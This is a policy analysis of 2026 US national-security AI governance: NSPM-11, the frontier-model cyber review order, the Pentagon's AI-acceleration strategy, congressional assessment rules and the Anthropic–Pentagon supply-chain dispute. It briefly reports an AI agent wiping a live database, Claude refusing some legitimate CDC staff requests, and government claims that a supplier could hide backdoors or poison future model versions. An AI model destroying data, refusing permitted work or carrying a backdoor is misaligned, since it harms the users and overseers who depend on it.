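The administration has made some progress on settling who will write the governance policy. Later in June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which set out how the Committee on National Security Systems works and the NSA director's role in protecting national security systems. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* explains that these systems must meet or exceed NIST's security standards unless the committee provides otherwise. The memorandum is about cybersecurity and does not by itself supply the missing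 rules on AI.

The Pentagon has kept building the organisations that will use autonomous weapons. Vincent obtained an internal memo of 30 November that requires the department to nominate a commander for the new Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. The milestones Vincent lists do not include a revised weapons directive.

The department has also struggled to follow the rules it already had. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's responsible-AI work in October 2026. The office overseeing that work had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,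 report shows*, adds that officials said some weapons and other projects do not closely follow the department's guidelines. The staffing count predates NSPM-11, so it does not show how the new policy is working, but it suggests that few people were in place to carry out the "rigorous oversight" Trump promised.

### The executive order of 2 June

Three days before signing NSPM-11, Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order that created the voluntary review of frontier models. The order deals mainly with the risk of hackers using powerful models, whereas NSPM-11 covers the government's own use of AI.

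For the review, the NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director uses the results to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, and may include operators of power grids or hospitals so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models.

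Industry objections may have shaped the final version. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

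The NSA has a large role under both documents. Under the order, it judges which models are dangerous enough for review. Under NSPM-11, it helps protect those models' developers from spies and helps write the test methods for the agencies' own systems. In principle, this could help agencies prepare for a new model before its release. But the order allows restrictions on what the government does with early access, so submitting a model for testing does not mean a developer has agreed to let intelligence analysts use it.

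The Commerce Department led the voluntary testing under Biden, but Trump's order gives it only a consulting role. The commerce secretary is also not among the fifteen officials to whom Trump addressed NSPM-11. The review is narrower than Biden's, since its benchmarks cover cyber abilities but not biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Other parts of the government may still test for those, but this order does not direct them to.

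### The memoranda side by side

| | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests new frontier models | The civilian AI Safety Institute, if developers agree, with classified tests by the NSA and Energy Department | No provision, but the separate order of 2 June creates a voluntary cyber review led by the NSA and other agencies |
| Who tests AI that agencies use | The agencies, with an independent review of high-impact uses where practicable | The agencies, using standard methods from the Pentagon, NSA and intelligence director |
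| What is forbidden | A specific list in the framework, including some biometric, targeting and nuclear uses | Censorship, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Who is accountable | Agency heads, chief AI officers, governance boards and a human chain of command | Commanders and agency heads, through the chain of command |
| What suppliers face | Simpler procurement and more competition | The same, plus a ban on disabling systems and the threat of termination |
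| Role of allies | Possible joint development and use of AI | A strategy for sharing findings about foreign AI threats |
| International norms | A strategy to promote them, including through the United Nations and the G7 | No provision |

The words "safety" and "human rights", which recur throughout NSM-25, do not appear in NSPM-11 at all.

### Rival readings of the change

Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assessed the new memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, sees "more continuity than change" in policy towards the agencies. Many of the tasks support his view, as both presidents wanted quicker purchasing, shared computing facilities, more technical staff and better protection against theft. Both also placed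 responsibility in a human chain of command, which Horowitz notes experts from both parties had long argued for. He adds that officials already expected the update to the weapons directive.

Horowitz's reading fits the orders to adopt AI much better than the limits on its use. A specific ban on untested casualty estimates differs from a general duty to obey the law, even if a careful commander would act the same way under both. The international part of Biden's policy has also shrunk to an exchange of findings about threats. Horowitz himself questions whether this White House will respect the checks that make accountability work, and what the country gains from losing access to a leading AI company.

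Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, calls the new approach "assured intelligence". In his account, the government depends on models it did not build and could not easily replace. It buys them quickly but insists on being able to test them and cut them off when they go wrong, and it uses contracts and several competing suppliers to keep any one company from gaining too much power over it. The assurance pillar supports his account because it covers all the AI that agencies adopt, while the strictest parts of Biden's framework covered only high-impact uses.

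Nguyen goes too far, though, when he writes that the directive is "neither deregulation nor acceleration". Trump's policy section opens with a promise to "accelerate the development and use of AI", and he rescinded the old safeguards before officials had written new ones. Under Biden, agencies already had to test their own systems and the NSA already had the job of classified cyber testing, so Nguyen also overstates the contrast when he describes Biden's testing as the work of a civilian standards body and Trump's as in-house. He makes a better point about who decides which uses of AI are lawful. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance but doesn't specify who settles disputes over what that includes, and Nguyen wants Congress to write the limits into statute.

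Klare offers the most favourable reading for people worried about AI risks, seeing the June documents as a turn towards caution. He stresses that the testing requirement departs from the administration's earlier guidance, which is true of Trump's first year back in office, when he told officials to undo Biden's regulation of advanced AI. However, NSM-25's framework had required more detailed tests. Klare also counts the surveillance clause as a new restraint, but it forbids only surveillance that officials have not authorised or that is already illegal.

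Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion, describing a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The two accounts differ largely because the article compares Trump's policy with Biden's, while Klare compares it with Trump's own policy a year earlier. Trump's policy became somewhat more cautious in 2026 but remained less restrictive than Biden's.

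*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Washington privacy group EPIC, is the harshest of the assessments. EPIC objects that Trump rescinded the framework of prohibited and high-impact uses and put nothing comparable in its place. The memorandum's text largely supports this, since it rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" at once and leaves the replacement to a later policy. Existing law and the weapons directive still limit the agencies, but the agencies no longer have a common list of what to avoid.

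EPIC also objects that the accountability pillar refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although privacy law and the Constitution protect many noncitizens too. The wording is careless at best, but it probably doesn't take away anyone's rights, because officials must carry out the memorandum consistently with the law and the surveillance ban isn't limited to citizens. Still, an official might take the wording to mean that noncitizens' data needs less care.

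The governance policy could address part of EPIC's complaint. Trump directed that it stay as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies in the White House's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). That document, which his budget office issued, still requires chief AI officers and risk management for high-impact uses. If the policy adopts those requirements, it will restore much of Biden's procedure, though it may not restore the specific bans on intelligence and military uses. The phrase "to the extent appropriate" also allows the policy to omit most of the civilian requirements.

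## The Pentagon's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026, five months before President Trump signed NSPM-11, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy named seven lead projects and set many deadlines in days or months, where earlier documents had mostly offered principles.

### From the 2018 strategy to the 2026 one

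The Pentagon wrote its first AI strategy in 2018, when it had scattered experiments such as Project Maven but no common plan. The strategy's main aim was to start spreading AI through the services. It made the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the focal point for that work and promised American leadership in military ethics and AI safety.

In 2020 the department turned its attention to trust and adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the people in charge can understand and audit how a system works, and "governable" means that they can shut it off if it behaves in unintended ways. A follow-up strategy in 2022 called responsible AI a "force multiplier" and stated that a single ethical review before purchase was not enough (Courtney, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, 2026).

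The 2023 adoption strategy prioritized what the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, calls the "precursors necessary for sustainable AI at scale". Its "AI Hierarchy of Needs" puts good data at the base, since a model working from bad data gives bad answers.

Hegseth's strategy prioritises speed. The 2023 strategy also called for the services to adopt commercial models quickly, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), but the new document is far more specific about how to do it. It also leaves out the ethical use of AI. Its section on responsible AI replaces "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'", and orders officials to write the right to "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

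The strategy does not revoke the 2020 principles, but it requires the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new orders. An officer who finds that the principles conflict with the new orders therefore has good reason to think the orders prevail.

### The seven projects

The Department of War (2026) calls the seven efforts Pace-Setting Projects. Each has a sponsoring organisation and one accountable leader, who shows progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The units due to take over the results had to demonstrate a first version within six months, by 9 July 2026. Every service, combatant command and defence agency also had to pick at least three projects of its own to run at the same pace, and the CDAO ranks them all by speed and impact.

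Three of the seven projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to work out how groups of drones can fight together. The Pentagon admitted in its invitation to companies that the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use cheap robots in large numbers, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). Companies compete at quarterly events called Crucibles, and the Pentagon wants the winning drones, with their software and tactics, ready for operational units within 90 days. A swarm has to combine drones from different makers and keep working when an enemy jams GPS and radio links. The invitation calls for "minimal operator intervention" under "meaningful human command", which leaves unclear how much control a person must keep.

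Agent Network is for commanders and their staffs. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching a set of databases and writing up what it finds. The project's agents scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department promises that the agents will not select or strike targets by themselves. They will still influence the choice, because a commander who has only seconds to decide will mostly consider the options they offer.

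Ender's Foundry builds simulations in which AI can try out tactics. It includes DARPA's *DISCORD*, a programme to build a "tactics engine" that combines live sensor data with simulation to produce new plans as conditions change. DARPA wants a range of very different strategies rather than just the best one, partly because an enemy could predict the best one more easily.

The two intelligence projects are less clearly defined. Open Arsenal is meant to shorten the path from technical intelligence, the study of foreign weapons, to new American weapons, "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". That speed seems possible for a software change, such as training a drone's vision model to recognise a new enemy vehicle, but not for anything a factory has to build.

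Project Grant is meant to move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This probably means using AI to vary military moves and measure how an adversary responds, instead of leaving forces in place and guessing at the effect. The strategy does not explain further, and Andrew Mapes of the CDAO described the project in almost the same words in an interview with Federal News Network.

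The last two projects serve the whole workforce. GenAI.mil, the chatbot website, opened in late 2025, before Hegseth signed the strategy. It started with Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified work, and the department wants to offer several models at every classification level. Enterprise Agents is meant to produce a "playbook" for building agents that handle office tasks.

### How the strategy speeds things up

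Hegseth wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. The main obstacle is the authorisation to operate, the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. Courtney, a Navy officer, writes that approval routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. To meet the 30-day deadline, the services would have to approve models at least three to six times as fast. Approval for the Army's office network also does not automatically cover its computers in the field.

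The strategy is also meant to stop offices from hoarding data. The CDAO may order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days, and he can fix the problem or take it to the deputy secretary. The time limit applies only to refusals, so an office could agree to a request and then take weeks to fulfill it.

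Access alone does not make data usable. Courtney notes that the services label and store their data differently. The Army cannot use a Navy model trained on sonar recordings until someone retrains it on Army data. Mapes told Federal News Network that none of the department's AI would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order".

Michael's office runs a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly to deal with other obstacles. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning the department's own rules but not acts of Congress. Hegseth lists testing, certification, contracting and hiring among the things that can block progress. The board could presumably let a project skip a test required by a Pentagon manual, but not one required by Congress. Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay. He would prefer a standing arrangement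 for the services to accept one another's approvals.

The strategy also ties funding to AI use. The CDAO measures how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions, and the department will mainly use these measures to decide which systems to fund and which to drop. Exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a budget review, so commanders have a financial reason to include AI whether or not it suits the exercise's purpose.

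### "Speed wins"

Hegseth's main argument is that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He judges that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The second sentence is ambiguous because the memorandum does not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals that its makers and users intend, but in a large bureaucracy it more often means getting every office to agree. Hegseth may have been complaining about bureaucracy, or he may have been telling the armed forces to use models that may not do what their users want. The sentence before it is about cycle times and adoption rates, which suggests the bureaucratic meaning, but the paragraph after it is about frontier models, which suggests the technical one.

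The Pentagon has good reason to hurry under either meaning. Frontier models improve so quickly that a model that spends two years in approval will be badly out of date by the time troops receive it. Meanwhile, they would be using older tools, which also make mistakes. Users find faults that testers miss, and the strategy calls for their feedback "within days not years".

Some of the delay also adds very little safety. Courtney gives the example of Air Force software that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would start again from nothing and would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence. Michael makes a simpler argument in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*: "Speed defines victory in the AI era."

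The first objection to Hegseth's position is that he compares two risks without estimating either or offering evidence. He also gives the same answer for software that drafts a report and software that proposes a target, even though a strike on the wrong building can't be undone the way a bad report can be corrected the next day. Monthly updates make the risks harder to estimate, because tests of last month's model are only partial evidence about this month's. When a whole force relies on the same model, a fault in it can also appear everywhere at once.

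In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, says he has watched AI agents do weeks of an analyst's work in an afternoon. He also mentions a company whose agent wiped a live database, and he thinks the danger is a "confident" agent that nobody supervises. An intelligence security official at the Pentagon was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents, but told Defense One that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

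Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, raises a more theoretical objection in that article. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so he argues that it must fail at tasks that need more. An agent can reduce this problem by working through a task at length or handing the calculation to ordinary software, but the objection is still a reason to test agents on the actual task before relying on them.

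Hegseth's judgement is convincing for office software and for approvals that repeat another service's work. It is much less convincing for targeting, and the Pentagon does not seem to apply it literally there, since it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it announced Agent Network.

### Results by late 2026

Officials quote the number of users more often than any other figure. In May 2026 Michael said it had grown from about 80,000 to 1.5 million within a year, according to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, dates the 80,000 to December 2025, which would make the rise even faster. GenAI.mil accounts for most of the rise, with more than 1.3 million users by May.

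Rogelberg puts the department's workforce at about 3.5 million, so roughly 43% of it was using AI. Hegseth gives a figure of three million personnel in his memorandum, which would raise the share to half. Either way, the website grew rapidly in its first six months or so.

The number of users does not show that the armed forces fight better. Someone who tries a chatbot once may count the same as someone who relies on it all day. Suppose a thousand staff officers use AI to polish their emails, while a dozen planners use it to discover that a brigade will run out of shells in a week. The planners would make up just over 1% of the users. To measure military effect, the Pentagon would have to run similar units through the same exercise with and without the tool, and compare how many targets they identified correctly or how long their supplies lasted.

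The strategy calls for measuring mission impact as well as usage. But impact is much harder to measure, and managers whose funding depends on the numbers will be tempted to raise usage instead.

Michael's own example of success was a report to Congress, which he said AI could draft in five hours instead of 200. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to produce its best report in five years. Both men were judging their own department's work. Congress demanded about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, so the time saved could be large if the AI-drafted reports are accurate.

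The fighting projects had fewer public results. In a Florida demonstration billed as a preview of Swarm Forge, one operator directed three drones that destroyed three separate targets, according to a company account in Defense and Munitions. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* reports that the CDAO then chose 25 companies for a larger event in June. Each swarm at that event needed at least four drones in the air at once. The results do not appear to be public, and four drones are far fewer than the massed robots the Pentagon says it lacks.

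The Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network in June, with Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, as contractors and three regional commands as partners. "Launch" seems to mean that work had begun. The CDAO's timeline starts with a framework for agents, followed by the first targeting agents within a year. At Ender's Foundry, DARPA was accepting proposals for its tactics engine until 9 July, the day the six-month deadline expired, so that part of the project cannot have met it. Progress on the two intelligence projects may well be secret.

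### The money for 2026 and 2027

The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. According to ExecutiveGov, the 2027 request includes more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them, three times the 2026 level. That implies about $25 billion in 2026. MeriTalk reports that the 2027 request also lists $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, including $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". These figures cover different categories that may overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

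The biggest increase is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones with US commandos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The group received $225.9 million in 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it for 2027, about 240 times as much.

Only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget, according to an April article in Breaking Defense (2026). The Pentagon put the rest into a separate $350 billion request that it hoped Congress would pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget bills by a simple majority. Republican Senator Susan Collins called this approach a "terrible risk". In August, Defense One (2026) reported that three of the four defence committees had published their bills and that none had addressed the $350 billion. By September, Congress had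 still not moved the request forward, according to Breaking Defense (2026). *FY2027 Defense Budget* (Gettinger, 2026) notes that Congress had also not passed the defence act or the defence appropriations for 2027 by then. The Pentagon may therefore get much less than it requested.

The autonomous warfare group could run into the same problems as its predecessor, Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in 2023 to field cheap drones in vast numbers against China. By 2025 the programme was "limping along", partly because it had no permanent home or steady funding, according to an article in Defense One (2026). The new group absorbed it late in 2025.

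The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September 2026, could provide the permanent home. It is separate from the seven projects and should bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Its planners were to talk to Congress by the end of December about its powers to buy equipment. They wrote in the memo Vincent obtained that if no legislation follows, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

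### Congress's slower timetable

The 2026 defence act became law three weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. Many push the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but two require it to work out how to judge and govern the technology. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these requirements because they are set by statute.

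Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare the department for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee must forecast how the technology will develop and what rivals may do with it. It must also write a policy for evaluating and adopting advanced AI, with safeguards to ensure that people still make decisions where appropriate.

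The committee may be a formality. It has to meet only once every three months, so it could meet three or four times before its report is due. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set it up, though the act does not require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans. Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even a few members of Congress could keep the committee from losing focus.

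Section 1533 creates a team, led by the CDAO, to write a standard method for assessing the AI models the department uses. The method must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. Hegseth's strategy does not cover ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department might buy, and brief Congress within 30 days of its main milestones.

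The act lets the Pentagon set the standard for passing an assessment. It also requires assessments only of "major" systems, those with at least 500 users in the department each year, and excludes systems still in research or testing. An experimental targeting tool used by 50 specialists would therefore be exempt, even though it could be riskier than a chatbot with a million users.

| Deadline | Task | Set by |
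|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2026 | Hand over data catalogues and choose projects to run at the new pace | Hegseth's strategy |
| 1 April 2026 | Set up the AI Futures Steering Committee | Section 1535 |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the model assessment team | Section 1533 |
| 9 July 2026 | Demonstrate first versions of the seven projects | Hegseth's strategy |
| 31 January 2027 | Send the steering committee's report to Congress | Section 1535 |
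| 1 June 2027 | Finish the standard assessment method | Section 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing the major AI systems in use | Section 1533 |

If the 30-day rule works, the Pentagon will have replaced its models several times before the assessment method exists, and the first full round of assessments may cover systems that troops have already used for two years. Congress had some reason to allow time to develop the method, since a hasty standard could be worse than none. But until the method is ready, the act does little to slow a project.

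The same officials are also responsible for both timetables. The deputy secretary receives the monthly reports on speed and co-chairs the committee on long-term risks. The CDAO has to deliver new models within 30 days and lead the team that decides how to assess them. This overlap could help, because the people who hear the warnings will have the power to act on them. But the CDAO will also set the criteria for judging whether it delivered models too quickly.

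A third provision, section 1513, comes closest to contradicting Hegseth. It requires the Pentagon to set security standards for AI contractors and, in doing so, to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks, a comparison that Hegseth's strategy treats as already settled.

The Senate's draft of the 2027 act contains more of both approaches. According to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee, it would require security standards for AI agents, put the review of autonomous weapons into law, and order a study of whether troops who rely on AI are losing essential skills. It would also direct the Pentagon to deploy agents across the department "at scale and speed".

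## How the US government obtains AI from private companies

Because the US government buys its frontier models instead of building them, its suppliers keep some influence after the sale. A supplier can rule out certain tasks through a usage policy in the contract. It decides how to train each new version, which affects what the model will refuse to do. It can also stop supplying new versions, leaving the government with a model that soon falls behind.

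Refusals by an AI model can cause problems even when nobody intends them to. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's later lawsuit against the Pentagon.

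### How a model reaches a classified network

Claude was the first commercial language model permitted to run on classified networks, according to Freedberg. The court's ruling describes how it came to be used on them.

A supplier needs a security clearance before it can support classified work. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. Other officials check the cloud service that runs the model, and in June 2025 they gave Claude the highest security certifications for unclassified work.

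The company also prepares a version for government users. Anthropic's is called Claude Gov, and the Pentagon has used it since March 2025. By January 2026, Claude Gov's usage policy allowed work that the commercial policy restricts, such as offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon gets Claude Gov through contractors, which build it into their own products.

Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model themselves. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with people's answers and reference results. Anthropic's only role in these tests is to respond to feedback. If the model passes, officials approve it for use.

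From then on, the installed copy does not change. Anthropic cannot see what users type, alter the model or switch it off. To update it, the company has to train a replacement, which goes through testing again. The usage policy is therefore only a contractual promise, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

### The "any lawful use" order

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy gave officials 180 days, or until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services. These terms let the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's own policy prohibits. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight's advice to contractors, warns that the terms will conflict with common commercial safeguards and suggests that some companies may need separate civilian and military products.

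The term does not specify who decides what is lawful. In practice, the government's lawyers usually decide first, often in secret. A use that violated only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would presumably still count as lawful.

Surveillance is one reason a supplier might want more than a promise to obey the law. Suppose an agency lawfully holds location records, purchase histories and social media posts for millions of Americans. Analysts alone could study only a few of those people closely, but a language model could profile every one. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

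### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

The dispute grew out of talks in the autumn of 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot website. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Both had already been in force in July 2025, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

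Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out autonomous warfare, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who negotiated on its behalf, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit.

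Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the January raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

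On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of it. If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without its limits on use. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

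Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and others stopped using Claude within days.

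Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and two others, Google and xAI, were already supplying GenAI.mil. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Some employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless backed Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary and docket of the case.

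Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. It rested on two laws that let the Pentagon keep risky products out of sensitive computer systems. Congress passed the older one because it feared that hostile actors could exploit a global supply chain to attack military networks. Yet the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the message "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

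### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress reserved challenges under the newer law for the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. The Washington judges refused to suspend the designation under the newer law. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to an order quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

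The courts' final rulings went in opposite directions.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from the 2011 defence act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
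| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the designation | A later chance was enough |
| Result | Judge Lin struck down the designation and the wider bans | The designation stands |

Lin found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The Pentagon's whole case was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael warned of hidden backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during an operation. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach an installed model and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could do that, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in public.

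The Washington majority gave more weight to future versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the judges wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", meaning that it cannot keep using old versions. They were willing to believe that Anthropic meant well, but held that under the 2018 law the risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

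Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read it as covering only deceptive acts, not a company's open enforcement of terms the government dislikes. Her reading seems more natural for a law about hidden tampering. The advantage of the majority's reading is that the Pentagon would not have to prove bad intent before removing a product that might fail.

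The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. It may not bar those contractors from doing other business with Anthropic, and civilian agencies are free to use Claude. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, writes that the September ruling lets the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude, which suggests that the removal was unfinished after the 180 days ran out.

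On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). There was no public sign of a decision by early December, and appeals in both cases could take years.

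### The NSA and Claude Mythos

Parts of the government kept using Anthropic's products while the Pentagon was removing them. In April, news organisations reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. That month, Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" on Mythos with senior White House officials. Freedberg reported in June that the NSA was still using the model, and he linked that use to the waivers in NSPM-11.

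Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not really fear Anthropic. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an agency might trust a model to look for bugs, where engineers can check each result, and still not trust it in battle. But the designation did not distinguish between such uses. The Washington judges had accepted Hegseth's wish for "a clean break" so that officials would not have to examine every possible use of Claude, yet the NSA's use appears to have been considered individually.

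### Should a supplier have a say?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but have no say in who runs Anthropic. If five suppliers each kept a list of forbidden uses, a commander would need to know which model each system used, and the rules of war would vary with the software. The lists could also change whenever a company had new managers.

If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, an officer facing incoming missiles might have had to call a company for permission to fire. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer argues that a company may turn down the government's business, but that the Pentagon must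 be able to make demands of a supplier its missions depend on.

Anthropic's best argument is that the people who trained a model have seen it fail in ways its customers have not. They can refuse to vouch for a use they consider unsafe without taking over the military's decisions. Amodei made this point to the Pentagon in January, when he wrote that the proposed limits came from understanding the models, not from "second-guessing" how the military runs its operations. The company had also stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon had worked under them without recorded complaint until the talks about GenAI.mil.

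Both arguments are sound about purchasing. Lin and Anthropic both accepted that a supplier may refuse a use and that the government may then buy from another supplier. But the democratic argument does not explain why the Pentagon needed to call the company a security risk. Michael's email of 4 March and the threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude suggest that Hegseth used the label mainly as leverage.

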